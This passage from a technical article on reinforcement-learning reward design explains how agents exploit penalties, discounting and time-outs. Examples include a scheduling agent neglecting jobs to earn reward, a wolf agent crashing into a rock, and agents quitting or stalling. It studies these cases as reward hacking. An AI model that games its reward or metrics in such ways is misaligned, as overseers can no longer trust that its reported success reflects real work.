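Middelhuis and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns a high reward without achieving the goal. But ignoring I completely may not earn the highest possible return. When no job needs J, the versatile employee could serve I while giving up little reward, and a policy that had never let the queue grow would earn much more from each of those jobs. PPO may have settled on a policy that is poor even under its own reward, because once the jobs in the queue had waited a long time, completing them earned too little to change the policy.

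How success was measured also mattered, because an average over finished jobs alone would have made the agent look excellent. *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* included unfinished jobs in the average, with the time they had accumulated when the simulation stopped. Xu and colleagues average only over completed tasks, but their agent has less opportunity to neglect work because a fixed rule picks the next task and the agent chooses only the server.

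### A penalty for postponing

To correct the behaviour, the designers gave the agent a penalty of 0.1 each time it postponed in the N-system. The agent then learned a much better policy, but still not a competitive one.

| Policy in the N-system | Mean cycle time |
|---|---|
| Longest-waiting job first | 6.0 |
| Hand-designed scoring rule with learned weights | 6.1 |
| Random assignments | 6.5 |
| PPO with the postponement penalty | 6.8 |
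| Shortest expected task first | 7.1 |

In another test, the arrival rate rose and fell over time. The PPO agent averaged 18.4 time units, compared with 15.7 for random assignments and 12.9 for serving the longest-waiting job first.

The penalty discourages all voluntary waiting, even when it is useful. When the versatile employee is free and only jobs for J are waiting, it can be best to hold that employee back for the next job that needs I. The penalty is also large compared with the rewards. A job that has already waited nine time units can bring a reward of at most 0.1, so the gain from finishing that job sooner cannot exceed the penalty for postponing. A smaller penalty would interfere less with useful waiting but do less to stop the original exploit. The designers recognised that the reward had biased the agent and left a better one to future work. This led to the reward of Middelhuis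 and colleagues, which penalises the agent for all unfinished jobs at every decision.

### When the reward is sound

The inverse-time reward, like any reward that falls with time, ranks policies correctly when a single job is certain to finish and its duration is fixed under each policy. The ranking is also correct when durations vary, as long as the better policy is at least as likely as the other to finish by any given deadline.

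It is much less safe if the job can fail. A policy that succeeds with probability p in T₁ steps beats one that always succeeds in T₂ steps whenever

p > (1+T₁)/(1+T₂)

If the quick policy takes 10 steps and the slow one takes 100, the quick policy needs to succeed only 11% of the time, compared with 40% under a discounted bonus at γ = 0.99.

With many jobs, the reward ranks policies more reliably if the agent cannot choose which jobs to neglect and if their durations vary little. Variation raises the average reward by a fraction of about σ²/(1+μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the duration. If σ is 10% of 1+μ, the increase is only 1%, so the reward can favour a slower, more variable policy over a perfectly steady one only if their means are very close. Processing times in the simulated business processes varied much more, because they followed an exponential distribution,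 whose standard deviation equals its mean.

A designer who wants to keep the formula can measure time in larger units by using 1/(1+kT) with a small k. For short enough times, this is close to the straight line 1 − kT. In the example of Middelhuis and colleagues, the pair of five-step jobs earns more than the pair taking 1 and 10 steps once k is below 1/35. The same change makes old jobs worth finishing. At k = 0.01, completing the job for I that had waited 100 time units earns 0.49, and delaying the job for J reduces the reward by less than 0.03. However, the incentive for speed becomes weaker relative to the reward for finishing at all. A job completed in 5 time units earns 0.95 and one completed in 10 earns 0.91, so the agent needs a good baseline or critic to detect the difference.

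## Why can an agent that receives only penalties learn never to finish, or to quit?

An agent that receives only penalties does best by receiving as few as possible. It can avoid a completion penalty by never finishing a job, and it can limit step penalties by ending the episode early, even by failing.

### Finishing as the only costly act

Suppose the clerk finishes a job in 20 steps in half of the attempts and leaves it unfinished in the other half. Under a completion penalty, the returns are −20 and 0. If the baseline is their average, −10, finishing has an advantage of −10 and not finishing has one of +10. The update therefore makes the actions in the unfinished attempts more likely. GRPO would scale these advantages to −1 and +1, so a smaller penalty would not weaken the effect.

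The completion penalty can work if the clerk has to finish every job. Without discounting, the penalties then add up to the total cycle time, so the policy with the highest return has the lowest mean cycle time. If the simulation stops at a fixed time, the designer can prevent the clerk from avoiding penalties by leaving jobs unfinished if each unfinished job receives a penalty equal to its age at that point.

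### How discounting makes delay pay

Discounting gives the agent another reason to delay, because it shrinks penalties that come later. Seen from the start, finishing after T steps costs

T · γ^T

Each additional step of delay multiplies this discounted penalty by γ(T+1)/T, which is below 1 once T exceeds γ/(1−γ). The discounted penalty therefore grows at first and then shrinks, with its peak at T = −1/ln γ, or about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

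| Job finished after | Cost at γ = 0.99 | Cost at γ = 0.999 | Cost at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 36.6 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.04 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 steps | almost 0 | 33.6 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 steps | almost 0 | 0.45 | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.999, finishing after 10,000 steps costs less than finishing after one step, which costs 0.999.

An agent that finishes well before the peak can improve its return by working slightly faster, but one that finishes after the peak improves it by working more slowly. An untrained agent may well start after the peak. Because a policy gradient follows the local slope, the starting policy can determine whether the agent speeds up or slows down. Wherever it starts, the best policy is never to finish, which has a cost of 0.

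The same thing happens to a job that is already waiting. Finishing a job of age a now brings a penalty of a, while finishing it one step later brings a discounted penalty of γ(a+1). At γ = 0.999, the later penalty is smaller for any job older than 999 steps, so the clerk gains by leaving the oldest jobs in a backlog.

### Quitting to stop the charges

With a step penalty, an unfinished job keeps costing 1 per step, so leaving it undone no longer pays. But quitting may pay if the episode can end without success, for example when a robot falls over or the clerk rejects a job. Suppose the agent can quit at once for a single charge K, while finishing takes T steps. Without discounting, quitting is better whenever

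K < T

Discounting changes the break-even point because a penalty of 1 per step then adds up to (1−γ^T)/(1−γ) over T steps, which never exceeds 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 for quitting is enough to make finishing the better choice for jobs of up to 68 steps, and a penalty of 100 is enough for jobs of any length.

If finishing is the only way out, a discounted step penalty ranks policies exactly as a discounted completion bonus does. The return for a single job is

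−(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) = γ^T/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ)

and the last term is the same for every policy. The step penalty therefore also favours uncertain finishing times and gives little incentive to finish a very long job. At γ = 0.99, finishing in 500 steps is only 0.66 better than never finishing, which costs 100.

Many designs combine a penalty c for each step with a bonus B for success. Suppose an agent that continues takes T steps and succeeds with probability p, while one that quits receives a penalty K. Quitting has the higher expected return when K < cT − pB, so the incentive to quit is stronger when the agent rarely succeeds. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, describes a game in which this happened. A program controlling a wolf gained 10 points for each sheep it caught, lost 0.1 points every second and lost 1 point for running into a rock. After 20,000 training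 iterations, the wolf had learned to run into the rock.

Hitting the rock carried the same penalty as ten seconds of chasing. A 20-second chase carried a penalty of 2, so it was better than crashing immediately only if the wolf had more than a 10% chance of catching a sheep. A wolf certain to catch one could chase it for up to 110 seconds before crashing became the better choice. A skilled wolf would therefore have scored higher by hunting, but this one had not yet learned to hunt well enough. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after training for longer.

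*ADAPT* (2026), a system for steering robots through dark industrial sites, has a stop action that ends the episode anywhere. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so stopping at once avoids at most 1 in penalties. If a success earns the full terminal reward of 10, continuing is better whenever the chance of success is above 10%. PPO also starts from a policy that has already learned to navigate by supervised training. *ADAPT* adds no penalty for stopping in the wrong place, because stopping early already forfeits the success reward and any later rewards for progress.

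A more direct remedy is to penalize failure itself. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots, gives a large negative reward whenever an episode ends in failure. By the break-even formula, the rough minimum size for this negative reward is the largest discounted penalty that the agent could avoid by failing.

An agent can also quit by standing still if the penalties stop at a time limit. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains simulated pedestrians with a penalty for the energy they use. Walking at the most efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing still. A pedestrian 30 seconds from the goal therefore uses less energy by standing until the end of a 50-second episode than by walking there. If the episode is longer than 60 seconds, walking uses less energy, but training is slower.

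The paper instead adds a final penalty for pedestrians that have not reached their goal. One version bases the penalty on the pedestrian's average speed towards the goal so far. The calculation uses a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, because a very low speed would produce a huge penalty and a negative speed would turn the penalty into a reward.

### How the sign of the rewards affects episode length

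The agent receives no rewards after a true ending, so the ending has a value of 0. Ending is therefore better than continuing if the remaining rewards are negative, and worse if they are positive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to end its existence whenever one is available, but if they are non-negative, it avoids any such action as long as another action has positive value.

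This bias can make an imitation-learning algorithm look better or worse than it is. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than from the agent. The agent earns a higher reward the more its actions look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward, −log(1−D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative.

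Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, fixed D at 0.5, so the positive formula gave the same reward for every action and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright longer earned more reward. But on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, an agent given a trained version of the same positive reward failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

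Kostrikov and colleagues explain this failure with a small example in which the agent can loop back and repeat an early step before finishing. At γ = 0.99, each loop delays the final reward by two steps and reduces its value by about 2%. Looping therefore increases the agent's return if the reward for the repeated step is more than about 2% of the final reward, and in their example it was about 63%.

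Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested positive and negative rewards with PPO on small grid tasks. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 20 test attempts per run. The constant rewards were about +0.69 or −0.69 per step. The learned penalty is log D, where D is the output of a trained discriminator.

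| Task | What ends the episode | Constant positive reward | Constant penalty | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in an empty room | The goal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key and reach a goal behind a locked door | The goal | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | Any door | 0% | 38% | 93% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | The blue door | 0% | 0% | 83% |
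| Cross a room with lava | The goal or the lava | 0% | 65% | 85% |

With a constant penalty, the agent solved the empty room because reaching the goal was the only way it could end the episode. With two doors, it never learned to open the red one before ending the episode with the blue one. With four doors, it went to the nearest, which was sometimes the red one. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25% for this task, the rate expected by chance, but its table gives 38%. The locked-door task also had only one way to end the episode, so the low success rate there probably came from the difficulty of finding the key and the goal.

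Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a reward for the state after the ending instead of fixing it at zero. This worked on their robot-arm tasks, but in Jena and colleagues' version, which used PPO, the agent succeeded in only 26% of attempts at a task that required opening the red door out of four. Jena and colleagues suggest that the learned reward did not distinguish a successful ending from other endings. With the reward log D − log(1−D), which can be positive or negative, agents succeeded in 91% to 100% of attempts across the five tasks.

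Even different implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks with three states and at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between two states or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task, where the best policy is to stay as long as possible, and −1 in the second, where the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible.

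Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of a standard adversarial imitation algorithm with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert when every reward was +1 but did worse than random actions when every reward was −1. The third had the opposite results. A high score on a task that needs long or short episodes can therefore come from an implementation's bias toward that episode length rather than from successful imitation.

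The bias also appears when the designer writes the reward directly. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, trained agents to balance a double pendulum, both with the original positive rewards and with 10 subtracted from every reward to make them negative. One program was based on PPO and the other on Soft Actor-Critic, an actor-critic algorithm that stores past experience, reuses it many times and encourages varied actions. The subtraction lowered the average score, measured with the original rewards, from 5,501 to 36 for the PPO-based program and from 8,662 to 36 for the other.

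These scores are consistent with agents that optimized the new reward. A nearly perfect run of 1,000 steps originally scored about 9,360, which becomes about −640 after the subtraction. A score of 36 corresponds to a fall after about four steps and becomes only about −4.

Kobayashi's remedy replaces the value of 0 at an ending with the critic's estimate for the last state, minus a margin. With negative rewards, this raised the scores to 6,020 for the PPO-based program and 8,132 for the other. But in a different simulator with positive rewards, the PPO-based program's average dropped from 8,341 to 5,976, although the results varied widely between runs. The remedy protects against a badly designed reward by making the agent pursue something slightly different from the reward it was given.

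Kobayashi also tested a real five-joint robot that hung from a bar and had to swing as widely as possible. Every reward was negative, and an attempt ended in failure if a motor drew too much current. The robot learned to fail as fast as possible when endings were valued at 0, but with the deliberate margin it learned to swing without overloading its motors.

### When a time-out looks like an exit

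If the software records a time-out as the end of the task, stalling until the time limit appears to be another way to end it. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid where each step carried a penalty of 1 and attempts stopped after 200 steps. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and can learn from stored experience.

When the program treated time-outs as endings, learning became much worse as the replay buffer grew, because old time-outs reflected an earlier policy's behavior and were misleading about the current one. Including the estimated future penalties at each time-out made the agent learn faster, and the size of the buffer then made almost no difference.

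The same correction had a smaller effect in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where it increased the total reward of simulated walking robots trained with PPO by about 10% to 20%, and the robots could learn without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nevertheless calls the distinction between termination and time-out the most consequential implementation detail. How much the distinction matters depends partly on how often attempts reach the time limit.

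Treating a time-out as a permanent failure causes a different error. It makes a policy look worse than it is, because some of the attempts that were cut off would have reached the goal with more time. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that evaluations of robot policies often treat time-outs this way.

### A step penalty that produced faster robots

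Despite these risks, a step penalty can work very well when reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three rewards for a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. The task had an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one.

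| Design | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time reward | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

With the minimum-time reward, a time-out does not end the episode. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the agent is penalized for the time the reset takes. For example, if the limit is 100 steps and each reset adds a penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. The agent therefore cannot escape the penalty by stalling or failing.

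Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward on each version of the task, using Soft Actor-Critic with the same settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave more variable learning curves. But the final policies trained with the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

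Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward. Those trained with the minimum-time reward did about as well as those trained with the guiding reward on the easy task, and better on the hard one. The policies trained with the guiding reward did poorly on the minimum-time task, partly because they had trouble slowing down enough at the target.

The experiment does not show why the minimum-time reward produced faster policies. An arm that reaches the target after T steps and stays there earns about γ^T/(1−γ) under the contact reward. This return differs from the discounted sum of step penalties only by a constant, so both rewards give such policies the same incentive for speed. The advantage probably came from another design feature, such as the requirement to stop at the target or the fresh start after each success. Vasan and colleagues did not test these features separately.

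### How often an untrained policy reaches the goal

A step penalty does not help an agent discover the goal. If every attempt is cut off after 200 steps without reaching the goal, every return is −200 and provides no basis for preferring one action to another. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal by chance in 20,000 steps. In simulations of the reaching task and of a task in which a robot catches a ball in a cup, agents learned better with time limits that let the untrained policy reach the goal more often.

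The longest time limit was not always the best. A longer attempt gives the agent more time to reach the goal, but it can leave the agent stuck where random actions achieve nothing. With the minimum-time reward, a designer can change the time limit without changing the task, so Vasan and colleagues recommend tuning the limit.

They suggest aiming for at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps, based on how their algorithm uses stored experience. The algorithm keeps the latest 100,000 steps, which would include about 50 hits at that rate. Each update draws 256 of those steps at random, so about one update in eight would include a hit.

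They then tested the rule on four real robots that had to learn from camera images, with a reward of −1 per step and five training runs per robot.

| Robot and goal | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create mobile robot, green sticky note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| UR5 arm, red shape on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | 6 seconds | 13.0 | 60,000 |
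| Vector mobile robot, charger | 30 seconds | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with training steps taking from about 40 minutes to 4.4 hours of robot time, not counting resets and charging. The Franka arm had 12.6 hits with a 3-second limit but only 7.8 with a 30-second limit. On the two arms, policies trained with the minimum-time reward were only slightly faster than those trained with a guiding reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

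These robot experiments show that about ten hits can be enough. They don't show that learning fails with fewer, because Vasan and colleagues chose set-ups that met the target. The number needed also depends on the algorithm. Soft Actor-Critic can learn from the same hit many times, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few updates. At 10 hits per 20,000 steps, a PPO batch of 2,048 steps would contain one hit on average, and about a third of the batches would contain none.

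In the closest comparison with PPO, Jena and colleagues trained an agent with a constant penalty. The agent succeeded every time in an empty room, where random movement could easily find the goal, but only 25% of the time when it needed a key first. They did not count how often the untrained policy reached either goal, so their results are consistent with the hit-rate idea but don't test it directly.

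Later theoretical work also supports the idea that the starting policy matters. In Vastola and Rajan's model, the exponential slowdown disappears when the agent starts close to the target, and learning time then grows only logarithmically with the initial error. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) finds that a slightly worse start can make learning take exponentially longer in a related model. Both models give a positive reward near the target rather than a penalty at every step. No later experiment appears to have retested the ten-hit rule.

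## Does raising or lowering every reward by the same amount change what is learned?

An agent can learn to prefer one action even when every action has a negative return. In the clerk's two-way choice, assigning returned 1 and postponing returned 0.2. Subtracting 2 from both makes the returns −1 and −1.8. Assigning now produces a REINFORCE update of 0.1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.05, and postponing produces one of 0.1 × (−1.8) × (−0.5) = +0.09. Their average is +0.02, exactly as before. Postponing has the lower return, so its update makes postponing less likely and assigning more likely, by more than the update from assigning does the reverse. This contradicts the common explanation that penalties cause trouble because every action looks bad and the agent has nothing to prefer.

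Lowering every return by the same amount leaves the average update unchanged. Lowering the reward at every step can change it substantially, because attempts may differ in length and longer ones lose more reward in total.

### When a constant changes the task

Without discounting, adding c to the reward at each step of an attempt that lasts T steps raises the return by cT. If every attempt lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does, every return rises by 200c and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent's behaviour affects T, a positive c rewards it for prolonging the attempt and a negative c rewards it for ending it sooner, as Kobayashi's falling pendulums showed.

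Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) state in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that a constant shift b never changes the best policy, because it adds b/(1−γ) to the value of every action. The shift adds that amount only if the rewards continue forever.

When finishing is the only way to end the episode, a little algebra shows what the constant does. Let the agent receive c at every step and a bonus B on finishing after T steps. Its return is

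c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) + Bγ^T = c/(1−γ) + (B − c/(1−γ)) · γ^T

The term c/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the same as it would be with no step rewards and a completion bonus of B − c/(1−γ). Setting B = 0 and c = −1 gives the earlier result that a step penalty acts as a completion bonus of 1/(1−γ). The formula also holds on average when T is random.

Adding a positive constant c to every step's reward weakens the incentive to finish. With a completion bonus B = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, c = 0.01 cancels that incentive, and any larger c makes never finishing the best policy. A negative c strengthens the incentive, unless the agent can avoid the penalties by ending the episode without completing the task.

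### Checking the identity on a chain

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared a bonus with a step penalty on a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, moves left or right, and has to reach the right end. The discount factor is 0.95. For each reward they calculated the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

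The smallest gap is at the start, where moving left only delays the goal by one step. With a bonus of 1, the delay reduces the value from 0.95⁵⁹ to 0.95⁶⁰, a difference of 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, the delay adds one more penalty, discounted to 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. The identity implies that the gap with the penalty is 1/(1−0.95) = 20 times the gap with the bonus, which matches the published figures.

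| Reward | Equivalent bonus | Predicted gap | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 20 | 0.0485 | 0.0485 |
| Both | 21 | 0.0509 | 0.0509 |

The penalty's gap is larger only because of scale. Sowerby and colleagues limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1, but a bonus of 20 would have the same gap as the penalty. For REINFORCE, multiplying all rewards by 20 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 20. GRPO removes this factor of 20 when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

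### Why the penalty sped up Q-learning

In experiments by Sowerby and colleagues, agents learned faster with the penalty than with the bonus. But these agents used Q-learning, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the penalty's advantage comes largely from the initial values of those estimates.

Suppose the agent's value estimates all start at 0. With a bonus at the goal, they stay at 0 until the agent happens to reach the goal, so it wanders at random. With a penalty for each action, the estimate for any action the agent tries drops below 0, so the agent keeps switching to untried actions, which are still at 0. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, who showed that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the bonus. Under the penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square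 of the number of states.

Sun and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks. Adding b to every reward has the same effect as lowering all the starting estimates by b/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from every reward is like starting with estimates that are 10 too high. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, an agent trained with the negative shift learned faster than one rewarded for visiting rarely seen states.

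A positive shift makes untried actions look worse than they are. This helps when the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, where it cannot check whether an untried action is as good as it seems.

A policy-gradient agent instead draws actions from its policy's probabilities, so an action with a probability of one in a million remains rare even if the agent has never tried it. A shift in the rewards affects its exploration through a different mechanism.

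### A shift is a change of baseline

REINFORCE multiplies each update by G − b, the return minus a baseline. Adding k to every return gives G + k − b, which is the same as lowering the baseline by k. Like any change of baseline, this changes the individual updates but not their average.

Individual updates matter because they determine what the agent tries next. Most returns exceed a low baseline, so whatever the agent does becomes more likely, even if it is a poor choice. The agent then repeats that action and strengthens it further. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most returns fall below it and the agent moves away from whatever it has just done, which they call non-committal behaviour.

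Chung and colleagues showed the danger of commitment with a two-armed bandit, a task with a single choice between two actions. The better arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. They set the baseline at −1, which has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action taken.

When both arms are equally likely, pulling the better arm raises its parameter by 4α, and pulling the worse arm lowers the same parameter by 2α. The average change is +α, which favors the better arm. But a few unlucky pulls make the worse arm more likely, and each further pull of the worse arm lowers the better arm's parameter by at least α. The better arm's probability then falls exponentially, and the agent may never try it again. Out of 100 runs at each of three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse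 arm, with 22% at the highest rate.

Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because both updates then favour the better arm. At any given moment in training, the minimum-variance baseline reduces the variance of the update to zero. Raising or lowering that baseline by the same amount has the same effect on variance but can affect the outcome differently. Chung and colleagues proved that the agent can get stuck on the worse arm if the baseline is more than 1 below the minimum-variance value. If it is 1 or more above, the agent at some point comes arbitrarily close to the best policy, but they could not guarantee that it stays there. Smaller shifts in either direction do not prevent the agent from learning the best policy.

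### Less noise with a worse result

With three arms, even the baseline with the least variance can fail. Chung and colleagues gave the arms rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They ran the natural policy gradient 15 times with each of four baselines.

| Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Least variance, minus 0.5 | Some runs settled on the 0.7 arm |
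| Least variance | Some runs settled on the 0.7 arm |
| Least variance, plus 0.5 | All runs reached the best arm |
| Average reward of the current policy | All runs headed for the best arm, sometimes slowly |

The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the middle arm's reward. Pulling the middle arm then makes that arm more likely, and the agent can commit to it. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, only the best arm's reward exceeds it, so every pull moves the policy towards that arm. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline always leads to the best arm, although its updates are noisier. A designer rarely knows the two highest rewards well enough to set this baseline directly.

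A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the farthest room. When the baseline was too low by 1, the natural policy gradient got stuck on policies that reached no goal. Higher baselines led to higher returns, although the agent did not fully settle on the best route.

Ordinary policy gradients are less vulnerable. Chung and colleagues proved that these methods eventually find the better of two arms with any baseline, though a run may stay near the worse arm for a long time. In the four-rooms task, shifting the baseline up and down by equal amounts made little difference to the ordinary method, and in one variant the higher baseline did worse.

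### Why the average return is a good baseline

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why the policy's own average return works as a baseline. Suppose the agent keeps taking the same inferior action and receives a positive reward each time. Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient raises that action's parameter by a roughly constant amount each time, so the chance of trying any other action shrinks exponentially.

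When the baseline is the average return, the agent commits to an action more slowly the closer it gets to always taking it. The average return approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage approaches zero. The probability of taking a different action then shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

Whether the agent ever stops repeating the same action depends on how quickly its chance of trying another one shrinks. If that chance is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, the probability that the agent never tries another action is about 29%. If the chance shrinks more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

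Mei and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with certainty. The variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance cannot explain this result. Reaching the best policy can still take a very long time. In a test with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the agent started with an 88% probability of choosing an action worth about 0.95, and needed about 8 million updates to move to the best action, worth 0.97. The proof also requires the true average return, and Mei and colleagues left open how using an estimate would affect the result.

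### Penalties with and without a good critic

Without a baseline, penalties tend to keep the agent from settling on one action, nearly the opposite of what the common explanation suggests. The larger risk is that updates can be too large. Suppose both of the clerk's actions return −200, so neither is better. At a learning rate of 0.1, one update reduces the probability of the action just taken from 50% to about 0.005%. If the clerk then keeps taking the other action, it needs roughly 1,100 attempts to restore the balance.

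A return of +200 for both actions does more lasting damage. The probability of the action just taken jumps to about 99.995%, and every repetition raises it further. Uniformly positive returns can therefore make the agent settle on whichever action it tries first, whereas uniformly negative returns make learning erratic.

Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change what is learned if the critic is accurate, because the critic's estimates shift by that constant and the advantages stay the same. GRPO has no critic, but it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so a constant added to every reward in the group cancels out. Rewards of 0 and −1 therefore train a model exactly as rewards of 1 and 0 do.

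The effect of a poor critic is harder to predict, because its estimates enter the advantage r + γV(s′) − V(s) twice. An error in V(s), the estimate for the current state, does not depend on the action, so it acts like a badly chosen baseline. An untrained critic that predicts 0 everywhere, when the whole returns it should forecast are −200, causes oversized updates of this kind. An error in V(s′), the estimate for the next state, depends on where the action leads, so it can reverse the ranking of actions.

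For example, suppose the critic has learned that the current state is worth −50 but still values an unvisited state at 0. With a penalty of 1 per step, moving to the unvisited state appears to have an advantage of −1 + 0 + 50 = +49. This encourages exploration, much as a penalty does in Q-learning, but it also draws the agent towards unfamiliar states that are worse. With positive rewards, the same error makes unfamiliar states look bad. The critic that contributed to zero collapse in Kumar and colleagues' auctions made this kind of error by leaving out a future payment.

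### Language models trained only on penalties

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested learning from penalties alone at large scale, using language models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, they trained one model only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only on its right answers, each with a reward of +1.

Raising the probability of right answers and lowering the probability of wrong ones are objectives that differ only by a constant, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With fresh samples, they therefore have the same average gradient. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training on right answers uses a baseline of 0, and training on wrong answers uses a baseline of 1. A third version, with a reward of +0.1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, corresponds to a baseline of about 0.91 and slightly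 larger updates.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, nevertheless differed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems harder than those in MATH.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
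| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with +0.1 and −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with penalties alone did nearly as well as GRPO when the model had one attempt at each problem. It also kept the model's answers more varied, so it did better than GRPO over many attempts. However, a difference of 3.3 percentage points on AIME is only one problem.

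Zhu and colleagues explain the variety by following the update for a single word. Rewarding a word makes every alternative less likely, while penalising it makes the alternatives more likely, in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them. These are the language-model versions of committal and non-committal behaviour. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise finds that words with positive advantages are the main cause of falling variety during training.

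Redistributing probability among the alternatives helps only if some of them are good. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that their models almost never solved at first. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained on either only the wrong answers or only the right ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles |
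|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Right answers only | 70.3% | 24.8% | 13.0% |
| Both | 71.0% | 42.6% | 21.0% |

The arithmetic of group averages helps explain the failure on puzzles. Let p be the chance of a right answer to a problem. The average gradient of the log-probability is ∇p/p over right answers and −∇p/(1−p) over wrong ones. Within a group, the advantages of all the answers sum to zero, so right answers supply a share 1−p of the average gradient and wrong answers supply p. If Wu and colleagues kept DAPO's group average, as their description suggests, dropping the right answers leaves about 41% of the gradient when p is 41%, but only 1.5% when p is 1.5%.

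*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found limits in mathematics to training on wrong answers alone. On a similar 7-billion-parameter model, the method only matched DAPO over 32 attempts. The paper concludes that training on just one kind of answer, right or wrong, harms reasoning.

### When the samples come from a different policy

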